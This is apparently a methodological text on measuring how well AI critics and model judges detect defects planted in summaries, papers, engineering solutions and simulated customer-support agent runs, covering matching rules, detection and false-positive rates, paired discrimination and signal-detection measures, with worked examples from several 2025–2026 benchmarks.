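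The critic has picked the right sentence for the wrong reason. The source does report the rise for the four branches, and the comment doesn't mention the figure. The critic also gave the clean parent 4 out of 5, with the same complaint about the same sentence. Before counting anything, the tester needs a *matching rule*, which defines what response to a planted defect is a catch. These are the results under five possible rules:

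| Matching rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The critic flags anything in the draft | catch | It failed the draft on one criterion |
| The draft scores lower than its clean parent | miss | Both scored 4 |
| The critic flags the right criterion | catch | The altered figure breaks the first criterion |
| The critic flags the right passage | catch | It quoted the altered sentence |
| The critic's comment describes the defect | miss | The comment is about the branches, not the figure |

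Rules for counting a catch range roughly from loose to strict. The loosest accepts any objection to the draft with the planted defect, so a critic that objects to 40% of sound drafts for no good reason would be credited with about 40% of planted defects without noticing any of them. Checking whether the defective draft scores lower than the original avoids this problem and works for critics that return only a number. However, a lower score shows only that something changed the critic's assessment. Many critics also give slightly different scores when they read the same draft twice, so the tester should average several readings of each version.

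Matching by criterion suits a critic that returns a verdict on each line of a rubric, but it works better for narrow criteria than for broad ones. The criterion "The source supports every factual claim" covers the whole summary, so a mistaken complaint about any sentence would count as catching the planted error in the figure.

Matching by passage is harder to satisfy by accident, but it works poorly for omissions. Copy B lacks its final sentence, so a critic can't quote it. For defects like this, the tester has to decide in advance what will count as a catch, such as a comment that the summary never states a conclusion.

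The right rule depends on what happens to the critic's output. If an editor will check each sentence the critic highlights, the critique of copy A is useful, because the editor will probably notice the wrong figure when comparing the sentence with the source. If another model will revise the draft from the comments, the critique is worse than useless, because the model would change "the four branches" and leave the 18%. A tester who doesn't know how people will use the critic can record the result under several rules, which adds little work once the critiques exist.

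### Matching by passage

The largest test of this kind is *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which has 713 pairs, each consisting of a machine-learning paper and an error that a model inserted to undermine one of the paper's main claims. Each critic read the paper as a PDF and returned up to ten passages, with the most serious problem first. *FLAWS* is meant for people who use critics to find suspicious passages, so it gives credit for pointing to the right place. It also limits the length of each passage, since a critic could otherwise succeed by returning the entire paper.

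The answer key for each error contains the altered text and any other passages that a model identified as affected by it. To compare a critic's passage $y$ with a passage $x$ from the key, a program counts the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It then divides by the length of the longer passage:

$$S(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\text{word changes needed}}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

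A score above 0.5 counts as a match. The program also tries shorter runs of whole sentences, so a critic doesn't lose credit for quoting an extra sentence on either side.

In the library example, the altered sentence has eight words. If a critic shortens it to "Loans rose by 18%", four of them are missing, so the score is exactly 0.5 and the match fails, even though it is clear which sentence the critic refers to. To handle cases like this, Xi and colleagues also count a passage if a model judges that it corresponds to the error in the key.

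To test the combined rule on 29 of the papers, two annotators judged whether each of five critics had found the error. They agreed in 253 of 285 cases and counted 63 catches among those. The rule credited 62 of the 63, plus six that the annotators had rejected. This is close agreement, but leaving out the 32 cases on which the annotators disagreed makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

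The number of passages a critic is allowed affects its detection rate much more than these small errors do, so a rate from a test like this means little without that number. GPT-5 had the best results of the five critics, all models from 2025. It found 9.0% of the inserted errors when only its first passage counted, 19.2% with three passages and 39.1% with ten. All three figures are lower than they would otherwise be because Xi and colleagues had already discarded errors that the model inserting them could find again.

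FLAWS does not penalize extra guesses. GPT-5 typically returned nine passages per paper, and the score depends only on whether at least one of them matched the planted error. The others might be false alarms or real problems that were already in the paper. A real problem can lower the critic's score if it takes the planted error's place on the list. Xi and colleagues chose papers that had passed peer review partly to make this less likely.

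### Checking the same text without the defect

In the library example, the critic also complained about the same sentence in the clean parent. A passage-matching rule applied only to the altered copy would count this complaint as a catch, even though it is unrelated to the edit.

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of engineering problems with worked solutions, and its evaluation includes a model judge that labels individual steps in a solution. To test four such judges, Gull and colleagues planted one defect in each of 120 sound solutions. Half of the defects changed one digit in an intermediate result. The other half misstated a rule, criterion or formula but left every number unchanged. Each judge saw the altered step and, separately, the original. A catch counted only if the judge flagged the altered step and passed the original, so a judge that flagged every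 step would get no credit.

This rule gives no credit to a judge that flags everything, but a judge can still catch some defects by luck. If a judge flags each step at random with probability $p$, the chance that it flags the altered step and passes the original is $p(1-p)$. A judge that flips a coin would therefore be credited with catching 25% of defects. The tester can see when this is happening by keeping both verdicts as well as the combined result.

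The judges in EngTrace had four labels: conceptual error, calculation error, a correct alternative, and "other", which covered irrelevant, nonsensical, invented or badly formatted steps. If only the two error labels count as flags, the judges caught at most about a third of the 60 misstated rules. If "other" also counts, the maximum rises to 33, or 55%. A judge that chose "other" rejected the step without labeling it an engineering error. Either count is defensible for some purpose, so the tester should choose one before seeing the results.

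### Judging whether a comment describes the defect

The strictest rule requires an *adjudicator*, a person, program or model that decides whether a comment identifies the planted defect. When McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, they used contractors as adjudicators. They showed the contractors the recorded description of each planted bug and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how well a critique included it, a measure they called "critique-bug inclusion". The contractors didn't know who or what had written a critique. They rated invented bugs and nitpicks separately, so a critique could get full credit for the planted bug and still lose marks for a false claim.

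A rating from 1 to 7 has to be converted to a yes or no before it can count toward a detection rate, and the choice of cutoff also affects the result. McAleese and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing critics with each other, because they found that contractors rated more consistently within a set of critiques of the same code than across sets. Contractors also agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug.

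Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave this job to models in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, which also dealt carefully with flags on clean drafts. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and made one clean copy and three altered copies of each. Every altered copy had four planted errors, one in each category: citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues. There were three grades of severity, and each combination of category and grade appeared once across a paper's three altered copies. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in total.

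A subtle general error might be "affect" in place of "effect". A clear numerical error changed a sample of about 290,000 galaxies to 29,000 in one place, and a blatant one made two shares of a whole add up to 115%. Models wrote the edits, and a program checked that each one changed the text in a single place, left the citations unchanged and still produced a working document.

Zubeldia and colleagues found no measurable sign that blatant errors distracted critics from subtle ones in the same copy. Critics caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. No copy had just one error, so they couldn't tell whether the presence of other errors made a difference.

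They tested twelve reviewing systems. Six paired a single model (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) with either a one-sentence prompt or a very long set of instructions. Two used Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs, with the same two kinds of prompt. Three were publicly available AI reviewers, one of which they ran only on the astrophysics papers. The last was their own system, Skepthical, which has separate modules for the four categories of error.

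Deciding which errors each review had caught took two stages:

1. Three models from different companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) read the review alongside the records of the planted errors. For each error, each model decided whether the review had detected it, gave its confidence, and quoted the matching text. The majority verdict stood.
2. If the models disagreed or were unsure, the Anthropic model judged the case again with the full PDF of the paper.

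First-stage votes were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. About 35% of cases went to the second stage, mostly because the verdicts were uncertain rather than split. The second stage confirmed the majority verdict in 92.3% of those cases and overturned 2.7% of all decisions. The high confirmation rate is weaker evidence than it would be from an independent model, because the model that gave the second opinion had already voted in the first stage, often with the majority.

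One of the researchers also judged every decision for a single astrophysics paper, without knowing the panel's verdicts or which system had written each review. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a catch that the researcher rejected, so the detection rate for that paper was 34.8% by the panel's verdicts and 31.1% by the researcher's. One person's check of one paper is weak evidence about a test of 30 papers, but the disagreements were notably one-sided.

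### When a flag on a clean draft is right

Zubeldia and colleagues used the original preprints as their clean copies, and nobody had repaired them or confirmed that they were free of errors. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. Some of these flags may have pointed to natural defects. If every flag on a clean draft counted as a false alarm, almost any thorough reviewer would have a false-positive rate near 100%.

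So the adjudicators had to decide whether each flag was right. A model first read the reviews of the clean copies, picked out the clear objections and sorted them into the four categories. The next step depended on the category:

| Category | How the adjudicators checked a flag |
|---|---|
| Citations | Two models read the cited papers, and a third broke ties |
| Numbers | A model turned the objection into a calculation, and a program ran it |
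| Mathematics | Skepthical's own mathematics module checked it, with algebra software |
| General issues | Three models from different companies read the paper |

Each flag was classified as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. Using calculations where possible is sensible, because the sum of a column doesn't depend on how persuasive the objection sounds. The choice of checker for mathematics is more awkward because Skepthical was one of the systems under test, so the module that had raised some of its objections also checked them.

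The first step also made it harder for a remark to count as a false alarm than as a catch. The model picking out objections was told to leave aside tentative points and matters of interpretation, but the panel looking for catches saw the whole review. A remark such as "the authors may wish to check this figure" could therefore count as a catch on an altered copy but not as a false alarm on a clean one. A tester can prevent this by applying the same threshold to both, for instance by ignoring tentative remarks everywhere.

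Judging flags on clean copies was much harder than matching known errors. Any two models' verdicts correlated at 0.90 or higher on the matching panel, but at only 0.32 to 0.58 on general issues in clean copies. The models could look up the answer for a planted error, but on a clean copy they had to decide for themselves whether a complaint was a real but minor problem or no problem at all. McAleese and colleagues found that people also agreed less about critiques of unaltered code.

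When the adjudicator confirms an issue, the draft is no longer clean on that criterion. The tester should either repair it and run every critic again or remove it from the clean set for every critic, not just the one that found the problem. The draft's altered copies need the same treatment because they contain the same natural defect. Even then, natural defects that no critic flagged will stay in the clean set, and each critic's miss will be scored as a correct pass.

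No way of counting ambiguous flags is perfect, but a tester can show how much they affect the false-positive rate. Suppose a critic reads 40 clean drafts and, on one criterion, raises a false flag on four, an ambiguous flag on six and no flag on the other 30. The false-positive rate is 10% if all the ambiguous flags are right and 25% if they are all wrong. Reporting that range is better than leaving out the six drafts, which gives 12% and hides the uncertainty. If the decision about using the critic depends on where the rate falls in the range, an expert should examine the six drafts. If several ambiguous flags result from the same phrase in the rubric, the criterion probably needs rewriting.

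Zubeldia and colleagues included ambiguous flags in the total but didn't count them as false. Their "false-positive rate" is the number of false flags divided by all the flags a system raised on clean copies. This *false share of flags* differs from the share of clean drafts that a critic wrongly flags, and it can move in the opposite direction from the number of false flags. On the 15 machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the short prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 with the long instructions, nine of them false. The false share rose from 9.2% to 13.0% because the number of other flags fell by a larger proportion.

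### How the adjudicator's mistakes change the rates

An adjudicator can err in two ways when matching flags to planted defects: by rejecting a real catch or by crediting a miss. Let $D$ be the true detection rate, $a$ the share of real catches that the adjudicator credits, and $b$ the share of misses that it credits by mistake. The measured rate is then

$$D_{\text{measured}} = aD + b(1-D)$$

In the one-paper check by Zubeldia and colleagues, if we take the researcher's verdicts as correct, the panel credited all 41 real catches and five of the 91 misses, so $a$ is 1 and $b$ is about 5.5%. With the same $b$, a critic that really caught 5% of defects would appear to catch 10%, while one that caught 90% would gain about half a percentage point. Generous matching therefore inflates the measured detection rates of weak critics most, which makes the gap between critics look smaller.

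In practice, $b$ differs between critics. The weakest reviewer in the astrophysics test had a measured detection rate of 1.1%, so the panel can't have credited 5.5% of its misses. An adjudicator can only mistake a comment for a catch if the review contains something close to the planted error, which is more likely in a long review with many specific objections. A tester should therefore check the adjudicator's decisions separately for each critic, especially when the critics' reviews differ greatly in length.

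On clean drafts, the measured false-positive rate falls when the adjudicator accepts baseless objections and rises when it dismisses valid ones. A lenient adjudicator, one that tends to believe the critic, therefore makes both the detection rate and the false-positive rate look better, because it counts near misses as catches and false alarms as real issues. The only human check in Zubeldia and colleagues' test suggests that the matching panel was slightly lenient. Nobody made a similar check of the decisions on clean drafts, where the models agreed least.

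A model might also be lenient towards critics from its own company. To test this, Zubeldia and colleagues took the eight systems built on a single company's models and compared the verdicts of that company's judge with those of the other two judges. The judge from the same company credited fewer catches on average, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning, so there was no sign of favouritism. The comparison can't detect a bias that all three judges share, such as a preference for a confident style.

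An impartial judge can still be inaccurate. Gull and colleagues also found almost no favouritism in a panel that assessed steps in engineering solutions, but each judge accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps in solutions from four of the five models it assessed.

The choice of judges on the panel can also change the measured detection rate. Zubeldia and colleagues scored the same reviews and planted errors without Google's judge, counting ties as misses. Skepthical's detection rate in astrophysics fell from 70.6% to 63.3%, and its lead over GPT-5.5 with the long instructions shrank from 9.3 percentage points to 2.6.

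It is therefore worth having a person judge a random sample of both the matches to planted defects and the flags on clean drafts, including cases where the models were unanimous and confident. Zubeldia and colleagues' second stage covered only the doubtful cases, so it could not have corrected an error that all three models made confidently.

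## Computing detection and false-positive rates for each criterion

After matching flags to defects, the tester gets the rates by counting. For a criterion $j$, the detection rate $D_j$ and the false-positive rate $F_j$ are

$$D_j = \frac{\text{copies with a defect planted under } j \text{ that the critic flags on } j}{\text{all copies with a defect planted under } j}$$

$$F_j = \frac{\text{clean drafts that the critic flags on } j}{\text{all clean drafts}}$$

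Here is an invented test. A critic checks summaries against three criteria: the source supports every factual claim (support), the summary covers every required point (completeness), and the calculations are correct (arithmetic). The tester has 100 clean drafts and makes 150 copies with one defect each, 50 for each criterion. The critic gives a verdict on all three criteria every time, so the results fit in one table:

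| Drafts | Number | Flagged on support | Flagged on completeness | Flagged on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support defect | 50 | 44 | 6 | 1 |
| Completeness defect | 50 | 3 | 24 | 1 |
| Arithmetic defect | 50 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Clean | 100 | 5 | 30 | 2 |

The diagonal gives detection rates of 88% for support (44 of 50), 48% for completeness (24 of 50) and 80% for arithmetic (40 of 50). The bottom row gives their false-positive rates, which are 5%, 30% and 2% respectively.

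Pooled across the criteria, the critic's detection rate is 72% (108 of 150 defects). That figure doesn't show that the critic misses about half of the incomplete summaries and wrongly flags about 30% of the complete ones. It also depends on how many defects of each kind the tester planted. With 100 support defects, 10 completeness defects and 40 arithmetic defects, the same critic would catch about 83%.

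Real results show the same problem. These are the percentages of planted errors that three of the AI reviewers tested by Zubeldia and colleagues caught in astrophysics papers:

| Reviewer | All errors | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5 | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3 | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 |
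| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0 | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 |

The totals are within a percentage point of each other, and they don't show that all three reviewers miss most citation errors. Claude Code looks best at checking numbers and worst at finding general issues, but each category has about 45 errors, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

### Reading the off-target flags

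The other cells in the invented table are off-target flags, and two of them need explaining. The critic flagged 15 of the 50 arithmetic defects (30%) under support, compared with 5% of clean drafts, probably because a wrong total is also a claim that the source doesn't support. The tester can check by reading the 15 comments. If they are about the wrong totals, the critic is right and the two criteria overlap, so the tester should narrow the support criterion or record those copies as breaking both. If they are about something else, the edits may have changed more than the totals.

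The completeness column has the opposite problem. The critic flagged 30% of clean drafts for missing content, but only 11 of the 100 copies with a support or arithmetic defect. Those copies are just as complete as the clean drafts, so it should have flagged about 30 of them. The critic may stop checking for missing content once it has found a more obvious error. Or the tester may have made those copies from drafts that the critic was unlikely to flag. Looking up its verdicts on their clean parents would show which explanation is right.

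For this reason it's better not to add those 100 copies to the clean drafts when computing the false-positive rate, even though they have no completeness defects. The combined rate would be 41 of 200, or 20.5%, which is too low for clean drafts and too high for drafts with other errors.

### Comparing each copy with its clean parent

A critic that flags 30% of complete summaries will also flag some incomplete ones without noticing that anything is missing. *Paired discrimination* corrects for this. It is the critic's flag rate on the defective copies minus its flag rate on their own clean parents:

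$$\Delta_j = \frac{\text{copies flagged on } j - \text{their parents flagged on } j}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Suppose the 50 pairs for completeness in the invented test came out like this:

| | Critic flags the parent | Critic passes the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Critic flags the copy | 11 | 13 |
| Critic passes the copy | 4 | 22 |

The critic flagged 24 of the 50 copies and 15 of their parents, so its paired discrimination is 9 out of 50, or 18 percentage points. Pairs with the same verdict on both versions cancel out, so the nine is the 13 pairs in which the critic flagged only the copy minus the four in which it flagged only the parent. For the other 11 flagged copies, the critic had also called the summary incomplete before the tester removed anything.

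In this case the tester could have got the same answer by subtracting the overall false-positive rate from the detection rate (48% minus 30%). That shortcut works only if the parents resemble the other clean drafts. Mohammadi (2026) shows in *trajectory-judge* how large the error can be when they don't.

The drafts in that test are records of an AI agent handling refund requests at a simulated customer-support desk. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the customer is eligible. It then refunds the exact amount allowed, or passes the case on if no refund is due, and replies to the customer. A fixed script plays the agent, so the clean runs are correct by design. To plant a fault, a program changes one step and replays the run, and the desk supplies the results of the changed step. The desk will pay a refund even if the agent never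 checked eligibility, so that the program can plant that fault.

Mohammadi tested judges on 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. One judge, the open model Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. A second judge used the same model but received every step, with instructions to check each one.

| Fault | Changes the reply? | Reply-only judge: detection rate | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: detection rate |
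|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | no | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | no | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds more than the amount allowed | no | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the case | yes | 100% | 66 points | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | 16 points | 18% |

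The reply-only judge couldn't have detected any of the first four faults, because they left the reply unchanged and the judge received the same text for the faulty run as for its clean parent. It gave both runs the same verdict in all 151 pairs whose parent was among the clean runs. Its detection rates of 34% to 76% on those faults therefore measure how often it objected to good replies.

The false-positive rates differ so much because the judge flagged clean runs far more often in some kinds of case than in others. It flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds reduced by a restocking fee, and 10 of 16 cases in which the customer had already received a refund. It flagged none of the 50 other cases in which no refund was due. The program could plant the two refund faults only in cases where the agent was supposed to pay a refund, which the judge flagged most often. It planted the two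 lookup faults across all kinds of case, so their rates are lower.

The judge detected 76% of excessive refunds, but it flagged the clean parents of those runs at the same rate, so its discrimination on that fault was zero. A tester who instead subtracted the judge's overall false-positive rate of 33% would wrongly credit it with 43 points of discrimination.

Grouping the faults by severity doesn't help either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to the wrong outcome for the customer and 45% of those that didn't, but 55 of its 105 catches in the more serious group were on runs whose replies hadn't changed, where it couldn't have seen the fault. Its paired discrimination was 39 points for faults that changed the outcome and 5 points for the others. All of that discrimination came from the two faults that altered the reply, one in each group, so the difference between the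 groups may reflect those two faults more than severity.

When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge's detection rates on the four invisible faults fell by as much as 54 points, to between 20% and 26%. The number of clean runs it flagged also fell, from 33 to 23 out of 100. Its paired discrimination on the four faults was zero both times, so someone tracking only the detection rate would have wrongly concluded that the judge had become much worse at finding them.

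### What the step judge could and couldn't do

The step judge caught all 200 of the faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. It differed from the reply-only judge in both what it saw and what Mohammadi asked it to do, so a further experiment varied the two separately. On those faults, a judge told to check each step scored 100 points of paired discrimination, while one that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply scored 69. It caught all 100 improper refunds, 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product and only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. Judges needed to see the steps to catch any of the four kinds of fault, but the instructions also mattered for the two less obvious kinds.

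The judge was weak at detecting invented promises, catching only 18% of them. The program had drawn each promise from a list of four sentences. The judge flagged the one about a voucher in all eight runs that contained it, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had also cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge approved all six steps and declared the run correct with 92% confidence. The 18% figure therefore mostly reflects how often the voucher sentence appeared, not how well the judge detects invented promises in general. Recording the exact wording of each defect, as well as its type, makes this kind of problem visible.

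A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs when told to check each step. Its detection rate was 99% and its false-positive rate was 100%. It named the correct step in 222 of the 300 faulty runs, so a test that counted only correctly located faults and included no clean runs would have given it a detection rate of 74%. The model's verdicts were useless for telling faulty runs from clean ones, though the steps it named gave some information about where the faults were.

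These results come from a single simulated desk and two fairly small models, so the step judge's high rates may not carry over to other tasks. The reply-only judge's zero is more general, because any judge whose verdict depends only on its input must, on average, treat identical inputs the same way.

However, the proportion of invisible faults depends on the test's design. An excessive refund did not change the reply because the program kept the script's original wording, including the correct amount. When Mohammadi let a language model play the agent, all 20 of its replies about refunds stated the amount it had actually paid.

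### Defects that never reach the critic

It is therefore worth checking, before running the critic, whether each planted defect changes the text the critic will receive, especially in long documents. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the reviewers Zubeldia and colleagues tested, reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, and some of the papers in their test were longer. It would miss an error on page 17 no matter how well it finds errors in the pages it reads.

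The problem is less obvious when a system divides a document among several models. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted contradictions between distant sections of four long documents, such as a contract that caps a liability in one clause and removes the cap in another. Either one model read the whole document, or five copies each reviewed some of the sections and the system combined their reviews into one report. GPT-5 caught 72% of the contradictions when it read the whole document and about 1% when five copies divided the document. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning fell from 77% to 26%.

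Each half of a contradiction looks fine by itself, so a model that sees only one half has nothing to flag. Fukui later found that the instructions assigning sections to models hadn't matched the documents' structure, which could have caused some of the drop. After correcting this for two documents and testing Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning, Fukui still found a drop from 87.5% to 15%.

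Whether such defects belong in the detection rate depends on what the tester wants to know. A user who relies on the whole system needs them included, since the system will miss them in real work. A developer deciding whether to replace the model or show it more of the document needs separate rates for defects that reach the critic and defects that don't. The defects that don't reach the critic also help check the test. If the critic seems to tell drafts with these defects from drafts without them at a rate better than chance, something in its input is revealing them or the tester has paired the drafts wrongly.

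### Counting pairs in which both verdicts are right

Some tests replace the difference with a joint measure like the one in EngTrace, which counts a pair only if the critic flags the defective copy and passes the clean one. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) call this "paired premise discrimination" in *RPCBench*. They gave models requests for recommendations containing a planted faulty premise and recorded whether the reply pointed out the problem. In one example, a user says a restaurant is closed on Sundays, although the data supplied with the request show it opens at 7:00.

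Eleven models each answered 400 matched pairs of sound and faulty requests, 4,400 pairs in all. They objected to 2,176 of the faulty requests (49.45%) and 24 of the sound ones (0.55%). In 2,158 pairs, or 49.05%, they objected only to the faulty version. From these totals we can reconstruct the other cells:

| | Model objects to the sound request | Model accepts the sound request |
|---|---|---|
| Model objects to the faulty request | 18 | 2,158 |
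| Model accepts the faulty request | 6 | 2,218 |

If paired discrimination were computed as a difference, it would be (2,176 − 24) / 4,400, or 48.9%. This is almost the same as the joint measure because the models rarely objected to sound requests. In general, the joint measure exceeds the difference by the share of pairs in which the critic flags only the clean version, here six of 4,400.

Joint score and paired discrimination can lead to different conclusions when a critic raises many false alarms. On completeness, the critic in the invented test has a joint score of 13 out of 50, or 26%, which is about what a coin flip would get. But its paired discrimination is 18 points, compared with zero for a coin flip.

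The near-absence of false alarms in this test also shows that the models were not just objecting out of habit. On the full benchmark of 4,623 faulty requests, however, they detected an average of only 51.5%. Average detection was 76.8% for requests that relied on information missing from the data, but 10.0% for requests that left out something the model needed to know. For example, one user asked which of two weight benches could support "my weight and the plates I'm using" without saying how much that was.

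### Separating ability from readiness to flag

A critic may miss defects because it can't tell defective drafts from clean ones, or because it only flags defects when it is very sure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, measures these two causes separately.

The theory assumes that every draft gives the critic some amount of evidence that a defect is present. This amount follows a bell curve for clean drafts and a second bell curve of the same width, centred on a higher value, for defective drafts. The critic flags a draft when the evidence passes a threshold. *D-prime*, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The *response criterion*, $c$, which is unrelated to the criteria in a rubric, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres. The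 critic leans towards passing drafts when $c$ is positive and towards flagging them when $c$ is negative.

Both can be computed from the two rates:

$$d' = z(D) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(D) + z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.05)$ is about −1.64. Spreadsheets and statistics programs have it built in. For completeness, $z(0.48)$ is −0.05 and $z(0.30)$ is −0.52, which gives a $d'$ of 0.47 and a $c$ of 0.29. These are the results for all three criteria:

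| Criterion | Detection rate | False-positive rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 88% | 5% | 2.82 | 0.23 |
| Completeness | 48% | 30% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Arithmetic | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |

The critic separates good and bad arithmetic about as well as it separates supported and unsupported claims. It catches fewer arithmetic errors mainly because its threshold for flagging them is higher. On completeness, the critic barely separates complete summaries from incomplete ones. Its $c$ is close to the value for support, so an unusual threshold can't explain the poor results, and moving the threshold can't fix them. With a $d'$ of 0.47, a threshold strict enough to cut false positives to 5% would catch about 12% of the defects, and one loose enough to catch 88% would flag about 76% of the clean drafts.

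Like a simple difference, $d'$ doesn't correct for a mismatch between the defective and clean drafts. The reply-only judge in Mohammadi's test flagged 74% of the runs with a skipped eligibility check and 33% of all clean runs, which gives a $d'$ of 1.08. If the false-positive rate were measured only on the parents of those defective runs, $d'$ would be zero. The assumption that both curves have the same width also needs checking, which takes more than one pair of rates. If the critic gives scores, the tester can compute $d'$ at several thresholds and see whether it stays the same.

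Chen and colleagues show that a model can identify a problem in its reasoning without reporting it. Seven of their models also produced a record of their reasoning. For requests with a missing detail, the reasoning identified the problem in about four in ten cases, but in 73% of those the final answer never mentioned it. This suggests that a low readiness to object accounts for many of the misses. To confirm this, we would also need to know how often the reasoning identified problems in sound requests.

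### When a rate is 0 or 100%

The formulas break down if the critic catches every defect or raises no false alarms, because $z(1)$ and $z(0)$ are infinite. The usual remedy is the *log-linear correction*, which adds half a draft to each of the four outcomes. In practice this means adding 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of drafts:

$$D = \frac{\text{catches} + 0.5}{\text{defective copies} + 1} \qquad\qquad F = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{\text{clean drafts} + 1}$$

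If the critic in the invented test had raised no false alarms on arithmetic, its corrected false-positive rate would be 0.5 out of 101, or about 0.5%. Its corrected detection rate would be 40.5 out of 51, or 79.4%, and its $d'$ would be 3.40. For a fair comparison, the tester should apply the correction to every criterion and critic in a test, including those whose rates aren't extreme.

The correction produces a number even when the data contain almost no information. When a system split the documents in Fukui's test, three models caught none of the contradictions and raised no false alarms. They showed no sign of discriminating, but each got a $d'$ of −0.17, as if they did slightly worse than chance. The negative sign comes entirely from the unequal numbers of trials. There were 160 chances to catch a contradiction and 96 chances to raise a false alarm, so the corrected detection rate (0.5/161)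 is lower than the corrected false-alarm rate (0.5/97).

Fukui sensibly doesn't interpret $c$ for models whose $d'$ is zero or below, but a positive $d'$ can also change a lot with a single response. Gemini 2.5 Pro got a $d'$ of 0.55 from three catches in 160 chances and no false alarms in 96. With one false alarm, its $d'$ would have been 0.14.

The two numbers can be informative when there are more flags to count. Across five configurations of Anthropic's models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, the detection rate rose from 5.6% to 26.2% while the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 9.4%. $d'$ rose only from 0.59 to 0.66, but $c$ fell from 1.86 to 0.96, so most of the apparent improvement in detection came from a lower threshold for flagging. Fukui attributes this to stronger alignment training in later models, but the comparison can't establish that,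 because the models differ in many other ways and the last two configurations are the same model with extended reasoning off and on.

### Two denominators for "false-positive rate"

Some papers, including the one by Zubeldia and colleagues, use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of a critic's flags that are false, so they divide by the number of flags instead of the number of clean drafts. By this measure, GPT-5.5's rate on the machine-learning papers rose under the long instructions even though it raised fewer false flags (9 instead of 12). The long instructions roughly halved the number of general objections, which were rarely wrong, so false flags made up a larger share of the total. An author who wanted to avoid answering baseless criticism would still be slightly better off with the long instructions.

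These counts don't show how many of the 15 papers received a false flag. Twelve false flags could be spread across 12 papers or all be on one. To compute $F_j$, the tester has to record which draft each flag belongs to.

The false share of flags is also misleading on truly clean drafts, where every flag is wrong and the share is therefore 100% for any critic that flags anything. Zubeldia and colleagues could get rates below 10% only because their unaltered papers contained real problems for the reviewers to find.

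The share of flags that are false depends on the mix of defective and clean drafts. In the invented test, the critic made 44 correct flags on support and 5 false ones on 100 clean drafts, so 10% of those flags were false. If the tester had used 1,000 clean drafts and the critic had flagged the same proportion, 50 flags would be false and the share would rise to 53%, even though the false-positive rate would still be 5%. The share of wrong flags in real use depends on how common defects are there, so it can't be calculated from the test set alone.

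Even a false-positive rate computed on clean material can be ambiguous, because it depends on whether scores or reports are counted. Fukui scored each report on a clean document four times, once for each contradiction in the document's other version. For Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, 9 of 96 scores were false alarms, which gives the 9.4% above. But they came from 6 of the 24 reports, so 25% of these reports contained at least one false alarm.

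### How false alarms add up over a rubric

The same thing happens with a rubric, because every extra criterion gives the critic another chance to flag a sound draft. If a rubric has $k$ criteria and the false alarms are independent, the share of clean drafts with at least one flag is

$$F_{\text{any}} = 1 - (1-F_1)(1-F_2)\cdots(1-F_k)$$

For the three criteria in the invented test, this gives $1 - 0.95 \times 0.70 \times 0.98$, or about 35%. With twenty criteria at 5% each, it gives $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Only about a third of sound drafts would then get through without a complaint, even though each false-positive rate looks acceptable on its own.

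False alarms are seldom fully independent. A draft's style may lead the critic to flag it on several criteria at once, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer drafts. In Fukui's test, false alarms affected 25% of the reports, but independent false alarms at the same 9.4% rate would have affected about 33%. With twenty criteria at 5%, the share of clean drafts with a flag could be as low as 5%, if the critic always flags the same drafts, or as high as 100%, if it never flags the same draft twice. The average is one false flag per draft in either case. The tester can avoid assuming anything about independence by counting the clean drafts that received at least one flag.

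This matters most when a single flag is enough to send a draft back for revision. If a rubric has twenty criteria and their false alarms are independent, each criterion needs a false-positive rate of about 0.26% to keep the share of clean drafts sent back to 5%. That is one false alarm in roughly 390 clean drafts, so 100 clean drafts are too few to confirm it.

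## How many drafts are needed and how certain the rates are

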